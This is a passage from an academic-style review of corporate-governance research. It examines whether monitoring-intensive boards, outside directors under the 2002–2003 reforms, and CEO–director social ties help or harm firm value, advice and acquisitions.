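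### Whether the boards caused the losses

Companies choose how to divide their directors' work, so one in trouble may give its independent directors heavy monitoring duties. Comparing it with other companies would then make the board's monitoring look like the cause of the trouble.

Faleye and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they replaced each year's board structure with the structure in 1998, or in the first year available up to 2000, which later problems could not have shaped. This earlier structure still predicted lower firm value in later years. Second, they used committee size and board independence in 1998 to predict which boards would be monitoring-intensive, and found that the predicted part was also associated with lower value. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes without a controlled experiment.

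Neither remedy deals with lasting differences between companies, because the draft compares companies within the same industry and year, not each company with itself over time. A mature business with few growth prospects may have had a small board and a heavy committee load for decades, and investors would value it modestly whatever its directors did. The second remedy also assumes that a board's independence in 1998 affected later value only through committee work, which is hard to believe. A standard statistical check found no problem, but it tests only whether the two predictors agree with each other, and both could be biased in the same way.

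The experiment created by the 2003 listing rules does not settle the matter, because the rules affected committee work even at companies that already met them. In their 2016 draft of *Death by Committee*, Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin found that the share of directors' meeting time spent in committees with only independent members rose from 20% in 1996 to about 45% in 2010 at companies that had already met the requirements, and to about 40% at the others.

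Their study reduces the concern that poor results cause heavy committee work. Boards met more often after poor share returns, but the proportion of meetings held by independent committees did not change. Their estimates of company value also compare each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies.

### Four explanations for worse advice

Secrecy is only one of at least four explanations for the lower value of these companies, and each would call for a different remedy.

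| Explanation | How advice suffers | Test that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Executives tell a strict board less | Compare what executives knew with what they reported to strict and lenient boards |
| Lack of time | Compliance work crowds out strategy | Give directors more time without changing how they monitor |
| Short-sightedness | Executives avoid risky projects that could cost them their jobs | Lengthen the period over which the board judges results |
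| Separation | Directors do their work in committees without insiders | Bring insiders into the room while keeping the workload the same |

Later writers sometimes treat secrecy as the established cause of these losses. Todd Milbourn and Kingsley Wabara, introducing their own research in the CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Religiosity, Higher Purpose, and the Effectiveness of Intense Board Oversight*, write that intense monitoring destroys trust and reduces the strategic information directors receive. Faleye and colleagues did not measure trust or information. Their finding that complex companies lose the most from intense monitoring doesn't identify the cause either, because a complex company has more to hide, needs more of its directors' time and suffers more from any failure of advice.

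### Directors who run out of time

The main explanation in the 2009 draft is lack of time. Faleye and colleagues assume that a director gives each company a roughly fixed amount of time, so time spent on an extra committee leaves less for strategy. When they have to choose, directors favour monitoring because neglecting it exposes them to lawsuits. The draft cites a 2007 survey in which 84% of directors said they were, at least to some extent, spending more time on monitoring and less on strategy.

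The results for board size and for directors without monitoring seats fit this account well. Larger boards have more people to share the work. The secrecy Adams and Ferreira describe would remain even if one director left the monitoring committees, since the rest of the board would be just as likely to take over a decision.

Trust could still play a part. In *Advisory Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011), Faleye and colleagues argue that a director who does little monitoring has more time for strategy and can also build trust with the chief executive. Such a director could hear in private what the chief executive would not tell the full board. Because the extra time and the trust come together, the value of these directors cannot show how much each contributes.

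Zhu (2022), in *Two Essays on Corporate Governance*, comes closer to isolating the effect of directors' time by studying university academics who sit on more than one board. When one of the companies was taken over, the academic lost that seat and had more time for the remaining boards, and patent applications at those companies then rose. The takeover need not have changed the remaining companies' committees or how strictly their boards monitored, so the result shows that directors' time matters for innovation. But the study covers only academics and the workload from other companies' boards, so it cannot show how much of the loss under monitoring-intensive boards comes from overwork.

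The assumption that directors' time is fixed also looks too simple. According to the 2016 draft by Adams and colleagues, the number of full board meetings did not fall after the reforms and may have risen slightly. Independent directors went from about six committee meetings a year to about ten, so they worked longer in total. Any loss of time for strategy must therefore have happened largely within board meetings. Adams and colleagues cite interviews that support this, including one with a director who complained that boards now spent over half their time on reporting requirements.

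### Executives who play safe

A chief executive may also respond to scrutiny by choosing safer projects. Faleye and colleagues argue that innovation requires tolerance for experiments and costly mistakes, and that a chief executive who sees the board as unsupportive will prefer routine projects with predictable results. The food company's chief executive might launch another flavour of crisps instead of spending five years on a new way of preserving food. The company would then innovate less even if the directors knew everything about both projects and gave excellent advice.

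Short-sightedness would lower research spending and reduce patents, but worse advice could do the same. A sharper test would compare boards that monitor equally hard but judge results over different periods. Milbourn and Wabara provide some of the evidence needed. They separated monitoring-intensive directors who had attended religiously affiliated institutions, a rough sign of personal religiosity, from the others. The religious directors were less likely to replace a chief executive over one year's performance and more likely to do so over two years' performance. Their presence was also associated with less earnings management. Short-sightedness would be a more convincing explanation if companies with these boards also innovated more, but the reported results cover dismissal, pay and accounts, not patents or acquisitions.

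Milbourn and Wabara also found that monitoring-intensive boards were no more sensitive to performance than other boards until a company's shares trailed the market by at least 5%. Chief executives who knew this therefore had little extra to fear from such boards if their results were ordinary.

Scrutiny can also encourage executives to innovate. Zhu found that companies with academic directors tended to dismiss chief executives who did not innovate. Whether monitoring makes an executive cautious depends partly on what the directors penalise.

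### Committee work without insiders in the room

The reforms shifted board work towards committees. In an early draft, *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* (2015), Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin calculated that committees accounted for 36% of board activity before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and 47% afterwards. They measured activity in director-meetings, so seven directors meeting five times count as 35. Among S&P 1500 companies, the share of committee activity with no insiders present rose from 21% to 41%. Companies gave existing committees more to do and created few new ones.

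The published study, *Death by committee* (2021), uses theories of small groups to explain why this could matter. A committee member with a vote can use private knowledge directly. An executive who is only invited to attend can influence the committee only through what he or she tells it, and so has a reason to slant or omit facts. If the food company's finance director loses a seat on the committee that reviews acquisitions, he or she may still attend, but now has to steer the decision by choosing what to mention. Removing executives from committees can thus lead them to withhold information, though they do so to influence a decision rather than to avoid dismissal.

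Adams and colleagues tested whether outside directors knew less by looking at the directors' own purchases of company shares. Directors must report these purchases, and investors pay attention to them because a director who buys may know that the company is doing better than its share price implies. If outside directors know less, the share price should react less to their purchases. The 2016 draft covers purchases reported between July 2003 and December 2010. Where a board did one standard deviation more of its work in independent committees, the share price reaction was 0.36 percentage points weaker for an outside director's purchase and 0.57 points stronger for an inside director's. Outside directors' purchases also performed about 1.4 points worse over six months, after the researchers removed trades that seemed to copy those of other directors.

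This is the closest the literature on committees comes to measuring what directors know. The measure is still indirect, because directors may not legally trade on important secrets and many never buy shares. The result also has more than one possible explanation. Outside directors would know less if insiders withheld information, but also if they spent their meetings on compliance and never discussed the business.

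One result in the 2015 draft favours separation over simple overwork. Adams and colleagues tested whether meetings did less for company value when committees handled more of the work. In their basic estimates, the effect was statistically reliable for committees without insiders but not for committee work in general. With a more elaborate method, they found it for both, but had doubts about how reliable the method was for committee work in general.

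Adams and colleagues found lower company value in every version of their study, but the size of the loss varies widely. For the increase in independent committee work around the reforms, the 2015 draft's main estimate is a fall in Tobin's q of about 0.7%, while the 2016 draft gives 4.1%. Their summary of the published article gives 2.49% when committee work is measured by meetings and 0.45% when it is measured by the responsibilities that companies list. The effect on acquisitions was negative, as in Faleye's study. A one-standard-deviation increase in the meetings measure was associated with an announcement return 0.72 percentage points lower.

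No study has yet isolated the effect of secrecy by chief executives. The evidence for lack of time is the most direct, and separation has some support. Either could explain a loss of advice even if every chief executive were candid.

### Reforms that improved acquisitions

Studies of other countries have found that reforms intended to make boards stricter can improve acquisitions. *Global board reforms and corporate acquisition performance* covers 31 countries and compares changes in buyers' announcement returns in countries that reformed their boards with changes elsewhere, finding that returns rose after the reforms. The improvement came from rules on board independence, not from rules on audit committees or on separating the roles of chair and chief executive. It was largest at companies where managers' and shareholders' interests conflicted most.

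Ahmad, Aktas and colleagues (*Board reforms and M&A performance*) studied reforms in 61 countries between 1985 and 2021 and also found higher combined returns from deals afterwards. Much of the change was a transfer from the target's shareholders to the buyer's after reforms in the target's country, so the result is weaker evidence on whether the buyer's board gave good advice. A British study by Dahya, Golubov and colleagues (2016) found that buyers with more outside directors did better when the target was a listed company, but not when it was private.

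These findings contradict a general claim that stricter boards make worse acquisitions. They conflict less with Faleye's result, which concerns how a board divides its work. Adding independent directors may help in a country where executives fill most boards, but an American company that already has six may lose by putting most of them on two monitoring committees each. Audit committee rules brought no gain, which is consistent with this but doesn't show a loss.

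Chen (2008) models the trade-off between monitoring and advice in *The Monitoring and Advisory Functions of Corporate Boards* and concludes that boards which advise more monitor less well, which leaves executives freer to serve themselves. A director without monitoring duties is therefore likely to be most useful on a board where enough others monitor executives.

Committees can also do work other than monitoring. The most common voluntary committee in the United States is the finance committee, on which directors with relevant expertise handle complex financial matters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Upside of Finance Committees and Why Firms Create Them* (2021) supports the view that every public company should have one. By contrast, Vafeas and Vlittis (2019), in *Board executive committees, board decisions, and firm value*, found lower market values at companies with an executive committee,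 a small group that can act for the whole board between meetings. They conclude that the drawbacks of such committees, including lost information, outweigh the benefits. Executive committees usually include the chief executive, so an insider's presence does not ensure that the other directors learn what the insider knows.

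## When outside directors help: the cost of learning about the firm

How much outside directors can learn depends on the firm as well as on its chief executive. An outside director of a supermarket chain can visit its shops, compare its prices with a rival's and read a dozen analysts' reports, while an outside director of a company with one experimental drug has few sources beyond the executives and scientists who work on it. Economists use the term "information cost" for how hard it is for an outsider to learn what a firm is worth and where its risks lie.

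A low information cost resembles a low c in Adams and Ferreira's model, where c is the chance that only the chief executive knows which projects are relevant. If c is low, the directors will probably learn this for themselves, so the executive's silence does less damage.

### Who should gain from more outsiders

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, found that adding outside directors improves a firm's performance when information cost is low and worsens it when information cost is high. Their July 2007 draft explains the reasoning and gives detailed figures.

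In their account, every firm is worth less when outsiders find it hard to understand, but the loss is greater if outsiders control the board. When the cost of learning about the firm is below some critical level, outsiders are the better choice, because they will stand up to the chief executive and know enough to do it well. Above that level, insiders are better. A chief executive who prefers insiders and has a say in choosing directors will keep insiders in control at some firms where outsiders would do better.

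A rule that forces outsiders onto every board should therefore raise the value of firms that are easy for outsiders to learn about, where insiders kept their seats only because they suited the chief executive. It should lower the value of firms that are hard to learn about, where insiders had a good reason to be on the board.

Researchers cannot test this idea by looking at which boards firms choose, because well-chosen and badly chosen boards would show the same pattern. Even a self-serving chief executive cares somewhat about the firm's value, and so will accept fewer outsiders when it is hard for them to learn about the firm.

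### Measuring information cost with analysts' forecasts

Duchin and colleagues estimated information cost from the work of stock analysts, who study companies for investors and publish forecasts of their quarterly earnings. They used three measures:

- the number of analysts who follow the firm, since more analysts produce more public information;
- the spread of their forecasts, since disagreement suggests that information is short;
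- the forecast error, meaning the gap between the average forecast and the earnings that the firm then reports.

Suppose fifteen analysts follow the food company and forecast earnings of 49 to 52 cents a share, and it reports 50. Four analysts follow the drug developer, with forecasts from a loss of 30 cents to a profit of 20, and it loses 45. The food company has a low information cost on all three measures, and the drug developer has a high one. Duchin and colleagues combined the measures into an index that runs from one (low) to three (high).

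The measures are indirect. Directors see budgets and internal reports that analysts never see, so they may understand a firm that analysts find confusing. Analysts may also disagree about something that nobody knows, such as next year's wheat price. The firm would then score as hard to learn about, even though the chief executive knows no more about the price than the directors do.

### What happened at firms that had to add outsiders

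The reforms of 2002 and 2003 made some companies add outside directors regardless of performance, so Duchin and colleagues could separate the effect of the directors from the companies' choice of them. In 2000, two years before Congress required fully independent audit committees, 36% of companies did not have one. Between 2000 and 2005, these companies raised their share of independent directors by 11.3 percentage points more than the others did. The researchers used this difference to predict how much each board would change, then related the predicted change to the company's performance, because the company's own troubles could have influenced the actual change.

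On average, extra outside directors had no clear effect on performance, but the results changed when the researchers let the effect vary with information cost. The table gives the draft's estimates for a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of independent directors, or one seat on a board of ten. Changes in Tobin's q are in logs, so they only approximate percentage changes.

| Information cost | Return on assets | Tobin's q | Share return over five years |
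|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +2.9 points | +19% | +88 points |
| Medium | −0.5 points (not significant) | −6% | +9 points (not significant) |
| High | −3.9 points | −31% | −69 points |

Duchin and colleagues repeated the test with every combination of the three measures of information cost and the three measures of performance. Outsiders did worse as information cost rose in all nine combinations, and eight of the results were statistically significant. Sorting firms by whether they had a majority of independent directors in 2000, instead of by their audit committees, gave a similar but weaker result.

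The effects are so large that they are hard to believe. Faleye and colleagues estimate that a monitoring-intensive board lowers q by about 5%, while Duchin and colleagues estimate that giving a single seat to an outside director lowers it by almost a third at a hard-to-understand firm. When Duchin and colleagues used the actual changes in boards, the same ten-point rise was associated with a q about 5% higher at low information cost and about 5% lower at high information cost. They think these smaller estimates are biased because firms choose their own boards, a problem their method removes. The larger estimates could also mean that the method picks up the effects of something besides directors.

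### Whether the reforms isolate the effect of directors

Much else changed at the same time. Clark (2005), in *Corporate Governance Changes in the Wake of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, identifies four sources of new governance policy in those years: the Act, the listing rules, governance rating agencies, and tougher court opinions, notably in Delaware. Linck, Netter and Yang (2008), in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, found that board committees met more often after the Act and that premiums for directors' liability insurance doubled. New directors were more often lawyers, consultants, financial experts and retired executives, and less often serving executives. Firms that had to change their boards may have ended up with different kinds of directors as well as more independent ones. Director costs also rose most at smaller firms, which could depress performance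 there regardless of what the directors knew.

The two groups of firms were broadly similar in 2000. Return on assets averaged 14.9% at firms that already complied and 15.4% at those that did not, and Tobin's q averaged 2.2 and 2.4. But the firms that did not comply were larger on average, and analysts' forecasts for them agreed more closely. The closer agreement fits poorly with the theory, which implies that firms avoid outsiders because information about the firm is hard to get.

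The draft's main finding relies on the assumption that, if no board had changed, firms that are easy to learn about and firms that are hard to learn about would have fared equally well after 2000. This is because information cost enters the calculation only in combination with the change in the board. But many firms that were hard to value lost heavily when the boom in technology shares ended around that time. Since the method predicts at least some rise in outsiders at most firms, it could attribute those losses to outside directors. Among the firms that had to change their boards, q rose by 8% where information cost was low and fell by 23% where it was high, but part of that gap might have opened anyway.

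The most serious criticism comes from Atanasov and Black (2021), who re-examined three of the apparently strongest studies that use a sudden change in rules in this way, including the one by Duchin and colleagues, in *The Trouble with Instruments*. The method requires the affected and unaffected firms to be similar and to follow similar trends before the change. When Atanasov and Black compared only similar firms, failure to comply in 2000 no longer reliably predicted a larger change in the board. In all three studies, the two groups had also followed different trends before the reforms. Atanasov and Black found the same problems in other papers that rely on these reforms. Duchin and colleagues posted comments on the criticism in November 2015. The published article cites them but still judges the method unusable for their study.

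This removes the main reason to prefer this evidence to ordinary comparisons between firms, which Duchin and colleagues themselves consider unreliable. Information cost may still matter.

Other work also supports the finding that the reforms had little effect on average. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, found that firms which had to change their boards did not outperform the market afterwards, and that the rules did not reduce excessive executive pay. They conclude that most firms had probably already chosen suitable boards, whereas Duchin and colleagues think some were protecting their managers. A 2017 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?*, calls clean evidence on the average effect "limited and contested".

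Any harm could also lessen with time. The data end in 2005, only about a year after most companies had to comply, when many of the new directors were still learning the business. Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie Board*, found that firm value rises and then falls as a board's average tenure grows, and they attribute the rise to learning on the job. If so, new outsiders might hurt a firm with a high information cost for a few years and help it later.

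### When the firm becomes easier to understand

Duchin and colleagues treat information cost as a fixed feature of each firm. In *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014) ask whether a firm becomes more open when outsiders join its board. The friendly board argument suggests that it would become less open.

They studied the rule that requires a majority of independent directors. About 30% of their firms did not meet it in 2000. At those firms, the average share of independent directors rose from 40% to 58% by 2004, compared with a rise from 72% to 74% at the others. Some firms removed insiders and other directors with ties to the company, but more enlarged the board, adding two independent directors on average.

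Armstrong and colleagues' main measure of openness comes from share trading. Dealers buy shares at a slightly lower price than they sell them, and part of this gap covers their losses to customers who know more than they do. When a few investors have good private sources, dealers widen the gap for everyone. The researchers estimated this part of the gap from how prices move after unexpected orders. At a typical firm that had to change its board, it was about 6% smaller than otherwise expected.

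They also looked at how this happened. Management published earnings forecasts more often, and there was weaker evidence that the forecasts became more precise. More analysts followed the firms. The quality of the accounts, holdings by institutions such as pension funds, and the number of shareholders did not change significantly. Openness improved more at firms that also had to make their audit committees independent and at firms whose boards grew. Some of the improvement came before firms complied and some after. Firms may have opened up to attract outside directors who would not have joined an opaque company, and those directors may have pressed for more openness once they arrived.

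Armstrong and colleagues faced the same difficulty as Duchin and colleagues, because Sarbanes-Oxley was changing financial reporting at the time of the reforms. They therefore ran a check with companies in which one owner held more than half of the votes, which had to obey Sarbanes-Oxley but were exempt from the majority rule. They paired 328 of these companies with similar ones that were not exempt. The companies under the majority rule had a larger fall in the trading measure, a larger rise in the number of analysts, and closer agreement among analysts. Their other signs of openness also improved more, but not significantly.

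This check answers part of Atanasov and Black's criticism, since the firms in each pair were similar at the start. It does not show that the two groups were moving in parallel before 2000. A company with a controlling owner may also care less about what it tells the stock market, whatever the rules on its board.

If the result holds, the firm and its board partly determine the information cost that directors face. But the change is too small to overturn Duchin and colleagues' classification of firms. Fewer than 2% of their firms switched between the easiest and hardest groups from 2000 to 2005. The drug developer could publish more forecasts and attract more analysts and still be harder to understand than the food company.

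Armstrong and colleagues also found limited evidence that some executives responded to a stricter board by disclosing less, as Adams and Ferreira would expect. They looked at firms whose managers probably had the power to resist, either because insiders owned many shares or because the current chief executive had been in office when most of the independent directors joined. After the majority rule took effect, managers at these firms published less precise forecasts and, to some extent, fewer of them. The other measures of openness did not differ significantly between these firms and the rest.

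### Share prices as a source that executives do not control

Directors can also learn from the company's share price. Suppose the food company announces its bid for the snack maker and its shares fall by 6% that morning. Some of the sellers may have spoken to retailers or studied the snack maker's customers. The directors learn that investors dislike the deal, and the chief executive cannot filter this information. But the directors can't tell from the price why investors dislike it, and they see the reaction only once the bid is public, when withdrawing is embarrassing.

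It might seem that a board which can read an informative price should be stricter, since it knows when to act. Ferreira, Ferreira and Raposo (2011), in *Board structure and price informativeness*, show in a simple model that this does not follow. Daniel Ferreira, who co-wrote the friendly board model, is one of the three. A chief executive is either able or weak, with equal chances. The share price reveals which with probability p. When it does, outside investors see it too, and a raider may buy the company and replace a weak executive whom the board has kept. When the price reveals nothing, the board may still find out by itself. The best level of independence, which here means the chance that the board dismisses an executive it knows to be weak, is

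i = [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)q] / 4k,

where r is the chance that a raider acts if the board does not, q is the chance that the board finds out by itself, and k measures how costly it is for shareholders to obtain an independent board.

Suppose k = 0.25, so that the divisor is 1. If r is 60% and q is 70%, raising p from 20% to 60% lowers the best independence from 0.64 to 0.52. When the price is informative, the raider does much of what the board would otherwise do, so shareholders have less need for a strict board. If r is only 10% and q is 30%, the same rise in p increases the best independence from 0.42 to 0.66, because the board relies more on the price for information and anyone else is unlikely to act on it. In general, a more informative price calls for a friendlier board when r and q add up to more than 1.

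To see which case is more common, Ferreira and colleagues examined 1,443 American companies from 1990 to 2001. They estimated how informative each company's share price was from the probability of informed trading, the share of orders that come from people with private information. Such people tend to trade in the same direction, so days when buyers heavily outnumber sellers, or the reverse, suggest that they are trading. The median probability was about 15%. Companies with more informed trading had less independent boards, held fewer board meetings and had more directors with poor attendance. The link with independence held when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. It was stronger at companies with few takeover defences, as the model implies.

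Armstrong and colleagues instead list this result among the evidence that firms have fewer independent directors when insiders know much more than outsiders. Both readings fit the data because heavy informed trading puts more information into the price, but also means that some investors know things that most do not, which is a sign of an opaque company. Armstrong and colleagues' own trading measure, which they count as a sign of poor openness, is based on much the same idea.

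Ferreira and colleagues found the same result with other measures of price informativeness, and they tried to establish the direction of cause by predicting informed trading from share turnover, analyst coverage and membership of the S&P 500. This method requires analyst coverage to affect boards only through the share price. Duchin and colleagues use analyst coverage as a direct measure of how easily outsiders can understand a firm, and in their data the firms with the most coverage for their size had boards that were 8.6 percentage points more independent in 1996. If they are right, coverage can affect boards directly and the method is invalid. Prices may still help directors, but this evidence cannot show that boards became friendlier because directors could rely on prices.

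### Easier firms and candid executives

When directors can easily learn about a firm, its chief executive has less power to withhold information from them. A chief executive cannot convince directors for long that margins are healthy if twenty analysts have published the opposite. In Adams and Ferreira's model, however, a lower information cost does not make the executive more candid. The highest level of board independence at which the executive still discloses depends on the value of advice and the private benefits of control, but not on the information cost, c. A lower c reduces what the board loses when the executive withholds information.

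Duchin and colleagues' results cannot show how much of the harm at hard-to-understand firms comes from secrecy. The drug developer's outside directors might make poor decisions because the chief executive hid a worrying trial result, or because they did not follow an honest two-hour briefing. A friendlier board would help with the first problem, but the second requires directors who know pharmacology.

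Armstrong and colleagues measured firms' public disclosure. They think it matters to directors because executives filter what they say in private. Securities law, auditors and analysts discourage false public forecasts, and a published forecast makes the internal budget behind it more believable. On this argument, more public disclosure also gives the board better information.

The two could still move in opposite directions. Suppose the food company's new independent directors insist on a yearly earnings forecast. The chief executive publishes one, so investors are better informed and the directors have a firm number against which to judge results. The forecast leaves out the chief executive's doubts about the snack maker's largest customer. Being judged against a public target gives the chief executive more reason to keep those doubts private, because raising them could stop the deal and,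 if earnings later fall short, provide evidence of poor judgement. The trading measure would show an improvement in a year when the directors heard less of what they needed to give advice.

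## Social ties between chief executives and directors

The food company's chief executive might hide doubts about the snack maker's largest customer from the full board but mention them to one director over a round of golf. That director may have been a friend since business school and still count as independent, because the 2003 listing standards do not count friendship as a disqualifying tie. Economists test the friendly board argument by comparing companies whose chief executives have social ties to directors with companies whose chief executives have none.

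### How researchers find a tie

Public records don't list a chief executive's friends, so researchers search biographical databases for places where the executive and a director could have met, such as shared schools, past employers, clubs and charities. Some also count a shared home region.

Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, studied S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2007 and counted four kinds of tie between a chief executive and an outside director:

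- both currently work for, or sit on the board of, the same other company;
- both worked for the same other company in the past;
- both graduated from the same school within a year of each other;
- both play an active part in the same club, charity or similar organisation.

In a given year, about 16% of outside directors had at least one social tie to the chief executive. Past employment was the most common kind, followed by clubs and charities.

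Schmidt (2015), in *Costs and benefits of friendly boards during mergers and acquisitions*, used a narrower measure. According to Schmidt's 2009 dissertation, an early version with almost the same title, the measure counts ties through clubs, charities, university boards of trustees, and business degrees from the same school at about the same time. It excludes ties through work and through professional bodies, because membership of those is often compulsory.

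Some of these matches happen by chance. A chief executive with a Harvard degree will match more directors than one with a Stanford degree because more directors went to Harvard. To correct for this, Schmidt built 10,000 random boards for each company from directors of companies in the same state, and subtracted the share of their members who matched the chief executive. On real boards, 5.9% of members had a tie to the chief executive, compared with 1.2% on random boards. About a third of chief executives had more ties than chance would produce, mostly through charities and other non-profit organisations.

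Database records can suggest a friendship that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Two trustees of the same orchestra may dislike each other, while a friendship formed through a love of food and wine, an example from Adams, leaves no trace in a database. Random errors of this kind tend to make a real effect look smaller than it is. A bigger problem arises if the records reflect something other than friendship, such as membership of a wealthy and well-informed circle.

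Measures of social ties suggest that the legal definition of independence misses many connections between directors and chief executives. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, found that 87% of boards were independent by the conventional definition, but only 62% were when social ties also counted. Fracassi and Tate found no reliable link between a company's value and its number of legally independent directors until they excluded those with ties to the chief executive. After the 2002 and 2003 reforms, companies added independent directors, but the proportion with ties to the chief executive stayed roughly constant.

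### More advice and more patents

Westphal (1999), in *Collaboration in the boardroom*, challenged the assumption that independence always makes boards more effective. Westphal surveyed chief executives and outside directors and found that social ties could raise a board's involvement and the firm's performance, because the two sides exchanged advice more often. Advice is closer than share prices to what the friendly board model describes, but its frequency does not show whether chief executives told their friends anything they would have kept from other directors.

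Outsiders can rarely judge a research project without help from the people running it, so innovation is a natural place to look for the benefits of candor. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2018) found in *Friendly boards and innovation* that companies whose chief executives had social ties to directors produced more patents and received more citations to them. In their 2017 draft, companies with one connected outside director had 7.5% more patents (roughly half a patent a year, on an average of 6.3) and 10.4% more citations than companies with none. The differences were larger for companies with several connected directors.

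Kang and colleagues compared companies with similar research budgets, so higher spending alone does not explain the extra patents. They also found that connected directors were more likely to sit on advisory committees than on monitoring committees, which fits the idea that they gave advice. But a lenient board may encourage a chief executive to choose riskier projects with the same budget, and some of those will produce patents. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of better advice from those of weaker monitoring.

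The kind of tie seems to matter. In one study, ties from school, clubs and charities were associated with more patents, but ties from a shared former workplace were not. The researchers suggest that former colleagues may also be former rivals. This could help explain why Fracassi and Tate, who include workplace ties, reached a more negative conclusion about connected directors. It cannot be the whole explanation, because their main results also hold for clubs and charities alone.

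### Pay, dismissals and bad acquisitions

Hwang and Kim found that boards without social ties to the chief executive paid the executive less, linked pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to dismiss the executive for poor performance. *Does the Rolodex Matter?* also found that chief executives who shared social networks with some of their directors were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results.

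The evidence on pay is less consistent. Balsam, Kwack and Lee (2017), in *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover*, found higher pay where the chief executive and a director had a friend in common, but not where the two had a direct tie. They suggest that directors with visible ties avoid generous awards that might provoke outrage. The finding on job security was more consistent, as both kinds of connection were associated with fewer forced departures.

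Fewer dismissals do not necessarily harm shareholders, who accept them in Ferreira and Li's model so that executives will ask for help. A chief executive's friend on the board may also know that a bad year was due to bad luck. *Does the Rolodex Matter?* tries to account for such knowledge and still finds that ties protect chief executives from dismissal. It also reports that connected chief executives who lose their jobs are more likely to find new and better ones. By Ferreira and Li's reasoning, executives with less to lose from dismissal should be more willing to admit a problem, even to a board with no friends on it.

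Acquisitions give a more direct measure of the cost. Fracassi and Tate examined 601 bids, each worth at least a tenth of the buyer's own market value. Over the three days around the announcement, buyers with many connected independent directors lost 0.8% of their value relative to the market, while buyers with few or none gained 0.15%. Bids by highly connected companies cost shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than other bids. Highly connected companies also bid more often.

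Almost all the losses came from companies with weak shareholder rights, such as those whose rules made a hostile takeover difficult. Among these companies, highly connected buyers lost 1.3% of their value when they made bids. Where shareholders had strong rights, investors reacted little to bids, whether or not the buyer was highly connected. Fracassi and Tate conclude that outside pressure can substitute for a strict board, so a company with both a friendly board and protection from takeovers has little to restrain its chief executive.

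### Whether the company lacks advice or discipline

Schmidt's dissertation shows how social ties can help some companies and hurt others. It covers 7,154 acquisitions by listed American companies between 1994 and 2006. Schmidt gave each acquisition two scores from 0 to 6, one for the company's need for advice and one for its need for monitoring, with a point for each sign of that need.

| Signs that advice is valuable | Signs that monitoring is needed |
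|---|---|
| The buyer has several lines of business | It holds unusually large amounts of cash |
| A director has financial expertise | Little of the chief executive's pay is in share options |
| The chief executive is new to the industry but the board is experienced | Its rules protect managers from takeovers |
| The chief executive is relatively young | Few long-term institutions hold its shares |
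| An independent director also serves on a board in the target's industry | It is entering a new industry after weak profit growth |
| It is entering a new industry after strong profit growth | It is buying during a wave of mergers |

A social tie between the chief executive and a director was associated with an announcement return 1.2 percentage points higher when the advice score was 2 or more, and 1.4 points lower when the monitoring score was 2 or more. Both differences are large relative to the average return across all the deals, which was only 0.6%.

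Schmidt also estimated the two effects together. Those estimates imply that a tie changes the buyer's return, in percentage points, by

−1.48 + 1.38 × (advice score) − 0.65 × (monitoring score).

| Advice score | Monitoring score 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −2.8 | −3.4 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| 2 | +1.3 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| 3 | +2.7 | +2.0 | +1.4 | +0.7 |

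One more sign that advice is valuable offsets about two signs that monitoring is needed. Suppose the food company is worth $10 billion and has several lines of business, a young chief executive, and a director who also sits on the board of another snack company. If its only sign of needing monitoring is a lot of spare cash, the formula gives a gain of 2 points, or $200 million. A company with three signs of needing monitoring, and a financial expert on its board as the only sign that advice is valuable, would lose about as much.

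By this formula, a tie raised the return by more than half a point in about 38% of Schmidt's deals and lowered it by more than half a point in about 44%. The gains and losses nearly cancel, so Schmidt's overall average is about minus a quarter of a point. Fracassi and Tate's results are compatible with this. They also found that ties hurt on average, and most where managers had the most protection. They did not sort companies by their need for advice, so they could not have seen the gains.

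Kang and colleagues also found that connected directors were associated with a larger increase in patents at complex firms and at firms that spend heavily on research, and with a higher Tobin's q where the need for advice was high. They identified complex firms using a method from a 2008 study by Coles, Daniel and Naveen, who argued that large companies with many lines of business need more advice. In their 2024 survey, Coles and colleagues consider how directors' connections affect both their ability and their willingness to advise and monitor. Friendship with the chief executive can make a director better able to advise, by bringing information, but less willing to discipline the executive.

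Several indicators in Schmidt's advice score describe what the directors know rather than what the chief executive lacks, which is a weakness. The results may therefore mean that a friend on the board helps when the friend has something to teach. One of Schmidt's tests supports this reading, because the buyer's return was 2.8 points higher when the chief executive had a tie to the same director who sat on a board in the target's industry. Such a director can ask the right questions about the target's customers, and the chief executive may be more willing to answer a friend.

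Schmidt's most extreme deals fit another explanation just as well, which is that friendly boards may let chief executives take bigger gambles, some of which pay off. In 83 deals between 1998 and 2001, the buyer's shareholders lost more than $1 billion over the announcement. Connected chief executives made 64% of those deals, compared with 31% of all deals in the period. But they also made 58% of the 50 deals in which shareholders gained more than $1 billion. Large companies are more likely to produce changes of that size, but the pattern remained after Schmidt adjusted for company size.

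### What happens when a connected director leaves

Chief executives help to choose their directors, so a tie may result from the chief executive's power. Fracassi and Tate found that companies whose rules protect managers more were more likely to appoint new directors with existing ties to the chief executive. Acquisitions can also create ties. Several of Citigroup's directors were connected to its chief executive, Sandy Weill, through earlier jobs at Travelers, which had merged with Citi's predecessor. In a simple comparison, the effects of a powerful chief executive or frequent acquisitions could therefore be mistaken for effects of ties.

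Fracassi and Tate studied directors who left because they died or reached the company's mandatory retirement age, since neither event should depend on the company's performance. Their data include 101 deaths and 866 retirements of independent directors. In 151 of these cases, the departing director had a tie to the chief executive. The other 816 departures show what happens when a company loses an independent director without such a tie.

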